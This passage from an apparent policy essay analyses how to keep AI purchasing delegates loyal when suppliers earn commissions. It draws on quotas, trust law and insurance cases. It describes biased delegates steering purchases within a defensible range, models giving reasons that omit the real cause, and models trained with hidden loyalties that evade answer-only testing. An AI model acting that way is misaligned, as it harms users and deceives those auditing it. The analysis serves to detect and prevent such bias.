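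Suppliers and insurers could also influence which options enter the draw. An insurer that sells one policy under two brand names would be entered twice, and a supplier with commission deals covering three of the five options would earn a commission 60% of the time. Drawing lots works best for true ties, where the user loses nothing by it and it leaves no choice for the supplier to influence.

### Quotas over many decisions

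A user can let the delegate make each choice but limit how often it picks an affiliated option. University grading curves work like this. A lenient teacher who may give only ten As has to decide which students deserve them. Without the limit, she could give everyone an A and defend each grade separately.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) explains the principle with two people who vote on a series of issues. When they disagree, it would be best to side with whoever cares more, but both will say they care strongly if asked. If each may say so on only one issue in every two, a person who uses the claim on the issue that matters less to them hurts themselves, so both have a reason to be honest.

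Jackson and Sonnenschein extend this to many independent decisions. Each person's reports must match the known frequency of each preference, and as the number of decisions grows, the share of wrong decisions falls towards zero. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the original paper, but the main result still holds.

The principal doesn't need to know the agent's bias. Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, looks for rules that work well against the worst agent the principal might face. If a school fixes how many students receive each grade, any teacher who agrees that better students should get higher grades will rank them honestly, however lenient or harsh she is. A looser rule that fixes only the class average works for a teacher who would raise or lower every grade by the same amount, but fails for one who would like to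 give every student a B. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) finds that quotas remain optimal when the principal is unsure what the agent prefers and what information he can provide.

The model of insurance cover shows how much this can achieve. Suppose the delegate buys cover for 50 tenants, and the amounts must average 0.5. It can't raise one amount without lowering another, so its tilt has no effect on the total. It will adjust every amount equally, and each tenant's error will be the difference between 0.5 and the average of the 50 right amounts. For *n* tenants, the expected loss per tenant is

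*L* = 1/(12*n*)

With 50 tenants, fixing the average leaves a loss of about 0.0017, whatever the value of *b*. Separate caps leave a loss of 0.0087 when *b* is 0.1, so fixing the average does better once there are ten tenants. This agrees with Frankel (2016), who shows in *Delegating Multiple Decisions* that caps on a weighted average come close to the ideal when there are many independent decisions. Kleiner finds that linking decisions helps even when there are only two. When the bias is so large that separate caps would leave the agent no freedom, the principal can fix the sum of the two actions and let the agent choose the difference between them.

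In the 50-decision example, the neutral rate is 20%, so the natural quota is ten affiliated choices a year. A fully biased delegate that fills the quota without regard to the user costs her £20 on each of those ten choices, or £200. It picks the best unaffiliated option in the remaining 40 decisions, but the affiliated option would have been the best in about eight of them, which costs her another £80. Her total loss is about £280 instead of £1,000. The table shows other quotas.

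| Most affiliated choices allowed in 50 decisions | Average yearly loss, biased delegate | Average yearly loss, loyal delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £100 |
| 5 | £190 | £50 |
| 10 | £280 | £11 |
| 15 | £370 | less than £1 |
| No limit | £1,000 | £0 |

A strict quota protects the user from a biased delegate but prevents a loyal one from choosing the affiliated option when it is best. If she thinks the chance that her delegate is biased is more than about one in three, she loses less on average with a complete ban than with a quota of ten.

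The theory suggests that a quota of ten could reduce the user's loss to far below £280. If every affiliated choice pays the same commission, the supplier earns as much from ten good ones as from ten bad ones. A delegate that gives the user's interests any weight should then use its quota where the affiliated option suits her best. If it could see all 50 decisions in advance, she would lose about £22 a year. A delegate trained purely to earn commissions would have no reason to choose those cases. If insurers pay more for policies that suit her worse, the delegate would use its quota on the worst cases, and she would lose nearly £500.

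A delegate could also use its quota on the decisions that pay the highest commissions. The user can prevent this by limiting the supplier's total commission to what a neutral delegate would earn. With the £100 and £2 commissions in the earlier example, that limit is £118, which allows only one £100 choice. In Kleiner's model, the best budget similarly weights each decision in proportion to the agent's bias in it.

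With only 50 decisions, chance also matters, because the affiliated option might be best for the user 14 times in one year and six times in the next. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) calculates how much harm such variation can do. If a doctor has to prescribe three drugs to 200 patients in fixed proportions, the expected share of patients who get the wrong drug is at most 10%.

Pooling many users under one quota would even out these differences, but it would also let the delegate treat some users much worse than others. For 10,000 users with 50 decisions each, a 20% quota allows 100,000 affiliated choices. The delegate could make all of them for just 2,000 users, who would each lose £1,000, and the total would still look neutral. Each user therefore needs a separate limit, even if it is looser than 20%.

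A quota depends on the neutral rate, as a statistical test for bias does, but small errors in that rate matter less. Ball and Kattwinkel find that if a quota understates the need for one of three drugs by one percentage point, fewer than 2% of patients get the wrong drug. Large errors do more harm. If a loyal delegate would choose the affiliated insurer 35% of the time, a quota of ten forces that delegate to pass over the best option seven or eight times a year, which costs the user about £75. If a loyal delegate would choose it only 10% of the time, the same quota lets a biased delegate choose it five extra times a year just for the commission.

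## Rules against conflicts of interest

Caps, quotas and lotteries limit what the delegate can do to earn the supplier's commission, but they leave the commission in place. Trust law instead targets the conflict of interest that such a commission creates. If a trustee stands to gain from a decision he makes for someone else, judges can undo the decision for that reason alone, without asking whether it was a good one.

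### Why a trustee cannot defend a fair deal

Suppose a trustee looks after a house for two children and buys it himself for £300,000, the price an independent valuer recommended. When the children grow up, they can have the sale set aside by showing only that the trustee was the buyer. He cannot defend the sale by proving that he acted in good faith and paid a fair price. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule. Only the children can choose whether to undo the sale, so they can reclaim the house if its value has risen and let the sale stand if it has fallen. If the trustee has already resold the house, they can claim his profit.

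In *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, Langbein (2005) traces the rule to judges who doubted they could discover the truth. In 1747 Lord Hardwicke worried that a trustee who dealt with himself could hide what he had done. Chancellor Kent, in New York in 1816, agreed that there might be fraud the beneficiary could not prove. An Ohio court explained in 1875 that judges undo such deals "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud". The tenant's brokers face the same difficulty, because they can see that a policy is defensible but not whether a commission led the delegate to choose it. The trust rule would not require them to determine this.

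Judges also wanted to deter trustees from making such deals. Langbein repeats an objection from the legal scholar Lionel Smith, that a self-serving trustee knows nobody will catch him every time. Suppose a supplier earns £20 from each biased choice and has to repay it only when someone detects the bias, which happens one time in ten. It keeps £18 on average. If *g* is the gain and *q* is the chance of detection, the total payment *F* removes the incentive only if

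*F* ≥ *g* / *q*

which is £200 in this case. The no further inquiry rule helps by raising *q*. The tenant's lawyers would have to find a commission, which leaves contracts and bank transfers behind. They would not have to find its influence on the delegate, which may leave no trace.

### Langbein's best-interest test

Langbein thinks the rule has outlived its reasons. When English judges settled it around 1800, their court had hardly any means of establishing facts. Witnesses gave written answers to questions lawyers had drafted without knowing what the witnesses would say, and nobody cross-examined them at a trial. He calls the rule "Bleak House law", after the Dickens novel about an endless lawsuit in that court. Modern courts can order a trustee to hand over documents and answer questions in person. Trustees also keep better records and have to tell beneficiaries more.

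He adds that conflicts of interest are everywhere and often harmless. A dentist who recommends a $1,000 crown profits from fitting it, but the patient may well need the crown. A ban can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In *In re Will of Gleeson*, an Illinois case from 1955, a woman who owned farmland died 15 days before the planting season. Her trustee was already renting the land, and he renewed his own lease for the year because good tenants are hard to find at short notice. The trust lost nothing, and he had told two of the beneficiaries in advance. The court still made him hand over his profit on the crop, even though a more cautious trustee would have left the field empty.

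Langbein would still presume that a conflicted deal is wrong, but would let the trustee rebut the presumption by proving that he acted prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest. American law has moved in this direction for agents under a power of attorney, who are perhaps the closest human equivalent of an AI delegate. Section 114(d) of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law quoted by JD Supra, protects an agent who acts carefully and for the principal's best interest, even if the agent also benefits.

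With an AI delegate, the result would depend on what the supplier had to prove. Langbein's standard is whether a prudent trustee in the same position would have thought the deal would benefit the beneficiary. A supplier could meet it by calling a few respectable brokers who would have bought the affiliated policy. That would be range review again, except that the supplier would have to produce the experts. A requirement to prove that the policy was the best available would be nearly as strict as the rule it replaced, because brokers disagree about which policy is best and the supplier would usually lose.

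Langbein's point about better evidence is also weaker for AI delegates. Documents and cross-examination can expose a trustee who lied about a valuation, but a delegate's file can be complete and still omit what influenced its choice, because AI models often give reasons that leave out the real cause. However, an experimenter can rerun a delegate with the commission moved to a different insurer, which no court can do with a trustee. If suppliers had to allow that test, Langbein's argument might apply better to AI delegates than to human trustees.

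The best defence of the strict rule is that trust beneficiaries are poorly placed to monitor a trustee and usually cannot leave. Leslie, in *Helping Nonprofits Police Themselves*, argues that strict rules make up for this. Langbein replies that beneficiaries find it just as hard to monitor a careless trustee, yet judges examine the merits when someone accuses a trustee of carelessness. But an expert who reads the file can often recognise carelessness, while in-range bias looks the same as good work. The tenant can leave more easily than a trust beneficiary, since she could switch to another delegate in an afternoon, but she never sees a reason to switch.

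Company law is more relaxed. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, judges normally presume that directors acted in good faith and on good information, and defer to their decisions. Traditionally, if the directors who approved a deal stood to gain from it, judges withdrew that deference and made them prove that the deal was entirely fair to the company. Amendments to section 144 of the state's corporation law in March 2025 made this scrutiny easier to avoid. A director's conflicted deal is now protected if the disinterested directors know the material facts and approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, or if the disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed vote. A company therefore has people without a stake who can review the deal first, whereas the tenant has nobody in that position unless someone appoints a panel.

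### How an insurer used deferential review

American disability insurance shows what can happen when reviewers defer to a decision-maker with a stake in the outcome. Many employees get this insurance through work, and the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs their claims. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges should decide a disputed claim afresh unless the benefit plan gives its administrator discretion. In that case, judges should overturn a refusal only if the administrator abused that discretion.

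The standard can be very lenient. Bogan and Fu (2006), in *ERISA*, quote a 2003 appeals court decision in a case against Unum, the country's largest disability insurer. The court applied range review, saying that an administrator's decision need only fall somewhere on a "continuum of reasonableness", even at the low end. Unum had a financial interest in the disability claims because it both decided and paid them.

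Judges who reviewed a refusal under this standard usually looked only at the file the administrator compiled. Meyers explains in *Discretionary Language, Conflicts of Interest, and Standard of Review for ERISA Disability* that a claimant could not normally search for evidence of how the insurer treated other people. A judge might see one refusal supported by a doctor's opinion and have no way of learning that the insurer had refused thousands of others on similar grounds.

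The wider practice became public in other ways. NBC broadcast allegations against Unum in October 2002, and three months later a California jury ordered the company to pay one policyholder $31.7 million. Insurance regulators from Maine, Massachusetts and Tennessee then led an examination with 49 participating jurisdictions. They found that Unum relied too heavily on its own medical staff, who misread outside doctors' reports in the company's favour. They also found that it failed to consider claimants' illnesses in combination and demanded objective proof of disability from people whose policies did not require it.

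In November 2004 Unum settled with the three states and the U.S. Department of Labor, and forty other states signed on. The company agreed to re-examine more than 200,000 claims it had refused since the start of 1997, change how it handled claims, and improve its oversight and governance. It paid a $15 million penalty and faced another $145 million if it did not improve. In 2008 a federal appeals court wrote that Unum had repeatedly refused claims it knew to be valid. The court said internal memos showed that senior officers had relied on deferential review to avoid detection and liability. It also linked the scandal to a trend among states toward banning the policy clauses that gave insurers discretion.

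Much of this was cruder than bias within the defensible range, because no such range includes a refusal that the insurer knows to be wrong. The refusals survived review because judges deferred to a file that the insurer had put together. A panel of brokers could make the same mistake if it relied on the delegate's own record of the thirty quotes. *Trust Law as Regulatory Law* (Langbein, 2007) treats the scandal as evidence that federal courts seriously misunderstood their role. Langbein's two articles are consistent, since a judge who applied his best-interest test would examine the merits of a conflicted decision without deferring to the person who made it.

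### A conflict as a tiebreaker

In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court decided how much weight to give an insurer's conflict of interest. Wanda Glenn, a Sears employee, had a heart condition that left her exhausted. MetLife paid her disability benefits for 24 months and sent her to a law firm that helped her claim government disability benefits. To get those, she had to show that she could not do any job, and she succeeded. Three-quarters of the backdated money went to MetLife and the rest to the lawyers. MetLife then decided that she could do a desk job and stopped paying her.

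The Court's opinion, published by FindLaw, holds that an insurer that both decides and pays claims has a conflict of interest. MetLife had argued that an insurer with a reputation for unfair refusals would lose business. The Court replied that employers choose the insurer for their staff and may care more about low premiums than accurate decisions.

However, judges must still defer to a conflicted insurer. The Court was reluctant to have them decide most cases afresh. It cited an estimate that plans refuse health claims from 1.9 million people a year, when federal courts received about 257,500 civil cases of all kinds in 2007. It told judges to weigh the conflict as one factor among several, which can decide a case when the others are closely balanced. The conflict counts for more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and here the Court cited Langbein's account of Unum. It counts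 for less, perhaps for nothing, if the insurer keeps its claims staff apart from those responsible for its finances, or penalises inaccurate decisions whichever side they favour. Glenn won because of the conflict combined with MetLife's other failings. The insurer had taken opposite positions on her health, each time to its own advantage, and had not shown its experts all of her doctors' reports.

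A panel could use a tiebreaker in the same way. In the example of 50 decisions a year, the panel cannot rank the five options, so the choice is nearly always closely balanced. If it counted the commission against the affiliated option every time, this would have the same effect as barring that option, which costs the user £100 a year whether her delegate is biased or loyal. The panel could use the Court's other factors to decide when the tiebreaker is worth that cost. It would apply the tiebreaker in every case to a supplier with a record of biased choices, and might never apply it to one that had insulated its delegate from its sales staff.

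Others wanted to go further. Before the decision in Glenn, Bogan and Fu argued that judges should apply the no further inquiry rule to conflicted insurers and decide the claims themselves. They quote an appeals court's remark that judges understand deference and its absence, but that the variations in between "blur into one another". Meyers proposed treating a conflicted refusal as presumptively void and giving claimants broad access to the insurer's documents. Both proposals require a judge who can decide whether someone like Wanda Glenn can work. They would help the tenant less, because a panel that stopped deferring to the delegate still couldn't tell which policy suited her best.

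### Proposals for AI suppliers

Several recent proposals would apply duties of loyalty to the companies behind AI delegates. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require suppliers to disclose commercial relationships that could influence a delegate, such as referral fees. Suppliers would need the user's consent before using the data they collect for anything other than carrying out her instructions, and before certain high-stakes actions. They could not steer her towards their own products or partners "in ways that materially undermine the user's interests".

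That last condition could be hard to apply to in-range bias. A tenant who gets a policy worth £20 less to her than the best one may struggle to show that the supplier materially undermined her interests, especially if respectable brokers recommend the same policy. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which was a discussion draft in August 2026, has a similar weakness. It would ban behaviour that benefits the company providing an agent "to the detriment of the user", so someone would have to show the detriment.

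Fiduciary law offers a way around this problem because a breach of loyalty does not depend on harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades shares using information from a client, which breaches the duty even if the client loses nothing. They would apply the same principle to a company that gathered intelligence about its competitors from the purchases its shopping agent made for users.

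Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, treats disloyalty that causes no harm as central to his account. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she profits has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgment made under a conflict of interest. The same reasoning applies to the delegate that buys a policy for the commission, even if that policy happens to be the best one for the tenant. Lange is mainly concerned with AI assistants that people use for months and that developers may train to keep users engaged. He argues that a developer takes on a fiduciary's duties by designing a system that presents itself as acting for the user and encourages her to rely on it.

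Under Lange's scheme, a developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise, it must neutralise the conflict so that it does not affect decisions about users, or stop the activity if that is impossible too. To neutralise a conflict, he recommends separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the system's behaviour, recording the reasons for each decision, and having independent reviewers examine the training. He thinks this is harder for AI than for financial advice, because an adviser's commission is separate from the advice, while an engagement measure may be part of what the model learns to maximise.

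Lange also says that a loyal developer may have a commercial interest, as long as it does not put that interest above the user's. This standard leaves room for bias within the range of defensible choices. If the supplier may keep its commission as long as the commission does not influence the delegate, someone has to find out whether it does, an inquiry the trust rule avoids. OpenAI's promise to run advertisements on systems separate from the chat model raises the same problem, because users cannot inspect the separation.

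The conflict is easier to remove when it comes from a commission. The supplier could charge the user a flat fee instead, or pass on to her any commission it received from an insurer. The delegate could then still buy from that insurer whenever its policy was best. In the example of 50 decisions, a user with a loyal delegate would lose nothing under this arrangement, rather than the £100 she would lose by barring the affiliated option. Trust law similarly requires a trustee to hand over his profit.

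Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would give suppliers more choice. A conversational agent with a conflict would have to disclose it, eliminate it or decline to answer. For example, an agent whose supplier was funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding to a user who asked about business loans. Disclosure is the cheapest option for the supplier, but it leaves the bias in place. A tenant who learns that one insurer pays a commission still cannot tell whether its policy is worse for her. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly argue that disclosure works only if people have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to choose.

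### What a ban could cost users

A strict ban would exclude many of the companies best able to build delegates. Amazon sells goods, Google sells advertising, and both sell cloud services. Erickson responds to doubts about feasibility by noting that law firms and medical practices could have raised the same objection, yet they operate under fiduciary duties. But a law firm can turn away the occasional client whose case creates a conflict, while a company that runs a large online shop has a stake in many of the purchases its users might delegate.

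A user can be better off with a biased delegate if the only supplier without other businesses offers a weaker one. Suppose that, in the example of 50 decisions, the independent delegate can rule out the two worst options but has to guess among the other three. This costs the user an average of £10 per decision, or £500 a year. A large retailer's delegate can judge all five options correctly but picks the affiliated one 40% of the time instead of 20%, which costs her £250 a year. The independent delegate would be better for her only if the retailer's delegate picked the affiliated option more than 60% of the time.

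Commissions may also pay for a free service. A delegate that picks the affiliated option 22% of the time costs the user about £25 a year, less than the £60 a year she would pay for a subscription at £5 a month. But she cannot make this comparison unless she knows how large the bias is, and a supplier that can change it without telling her could increase it once she stops checking.

Lange mentions critics' objections to earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries: the platforms' conflicts are built into their business, courts could not enforce the duty on such a scale, and calling platforms fiduciaries might discourage stronger measures. He tries to avoid these objections by limiting his account to assistants that people use over a long period and offering it as an addition to regulation and competition policy. A travel agent program that someone uses once a year might fall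 outside his account.

Removing the commission also does not remove preferences that nobody paid for. Models favour famous brands and pick up preferences from other models during training, even when no supplier gains. A ban on conflicts of interest would remove one cause of bias and the supplier's reason for leaving it uncorrected, but someone would still have to test how well the delegate chooses.

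### Checking that the supplier has no stake

A ban works only if somebody can tell whether the supplier has complied, and outsiders who see only a delegate's answers may not be able to. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train open models to have hidden loyalties that testing based only on answers fails to reveal. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, an account of a workshop at Stanford in April 2025, suggests auditing agents independently and running simulations in a controlled environment. Inspectors with access to the supplier could also look for the causes of a bias.

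Payments are the easiest place to start because accountants know how to trace money, and the auditors who look for bias in a company's estimates already have access to its books. But a list of commissions would be incomplete, because a supplier can gain in other ways. It may own part of the insurer, or the insurer may agree to buy advertising or cloud services from it. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the whole relationship between the two companies.

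The delegate's instructions are short and easy to read, but a supplier can change them in a minute. One sentence about favouring sponsors was enough to bias most of the models in the flight experiment. Inspectors would need a dated record of every version the supplier ran with real users, including any instructions added by a travel company or bank that built its delegate on another company's model.

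Training is the hardest part to check. Inspectors could find out whether the supplier rewarded the model for sales, clicks or time spent, and whether the supplier told the people or models that rated answers to prefer certain companies. Clean training data would be weaker evidence because, as Parikh's search showed, a model can have brand preferences that its training data hardly explain. Inspectors could also compare the model's choices with those of a copy trained without the suspect reward.

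In discussing how developers should monitor harm to users, Lange describes reviewers who would have no commercial relationship with the developer. They would see its training data, monitoring systems and estimates of what better monitoring would cost, and could publish their findings.

Outside organisations already test some AI companies' models. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models' dangerous abilities, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo Research has tested models from both companies for deception.

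Assessors like these could probably recognise a reward for sales in a training run, if a company let them look for one. But neither organisation is a financial auditor, and access to a model does not necessarily include access to contracts with advertisers or insurers. An assessor working with OpenAI or Anthropic would also not see the commissions earned by a separate company that runs its own delegate on their models.

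If inspectors had the right access, their findings could reassure the tenant more than a panel's. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the supplier has a hidden stake in her insurance, and inspectors would discover such a stake four times out of five. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. Fifty passes from a panel that checks only whether choices fall within the defensible range would leave it at 10%. But the supplier could sign a commission deal the week after the inspectors leave, so it would also have to report each new deal to them upon signing.
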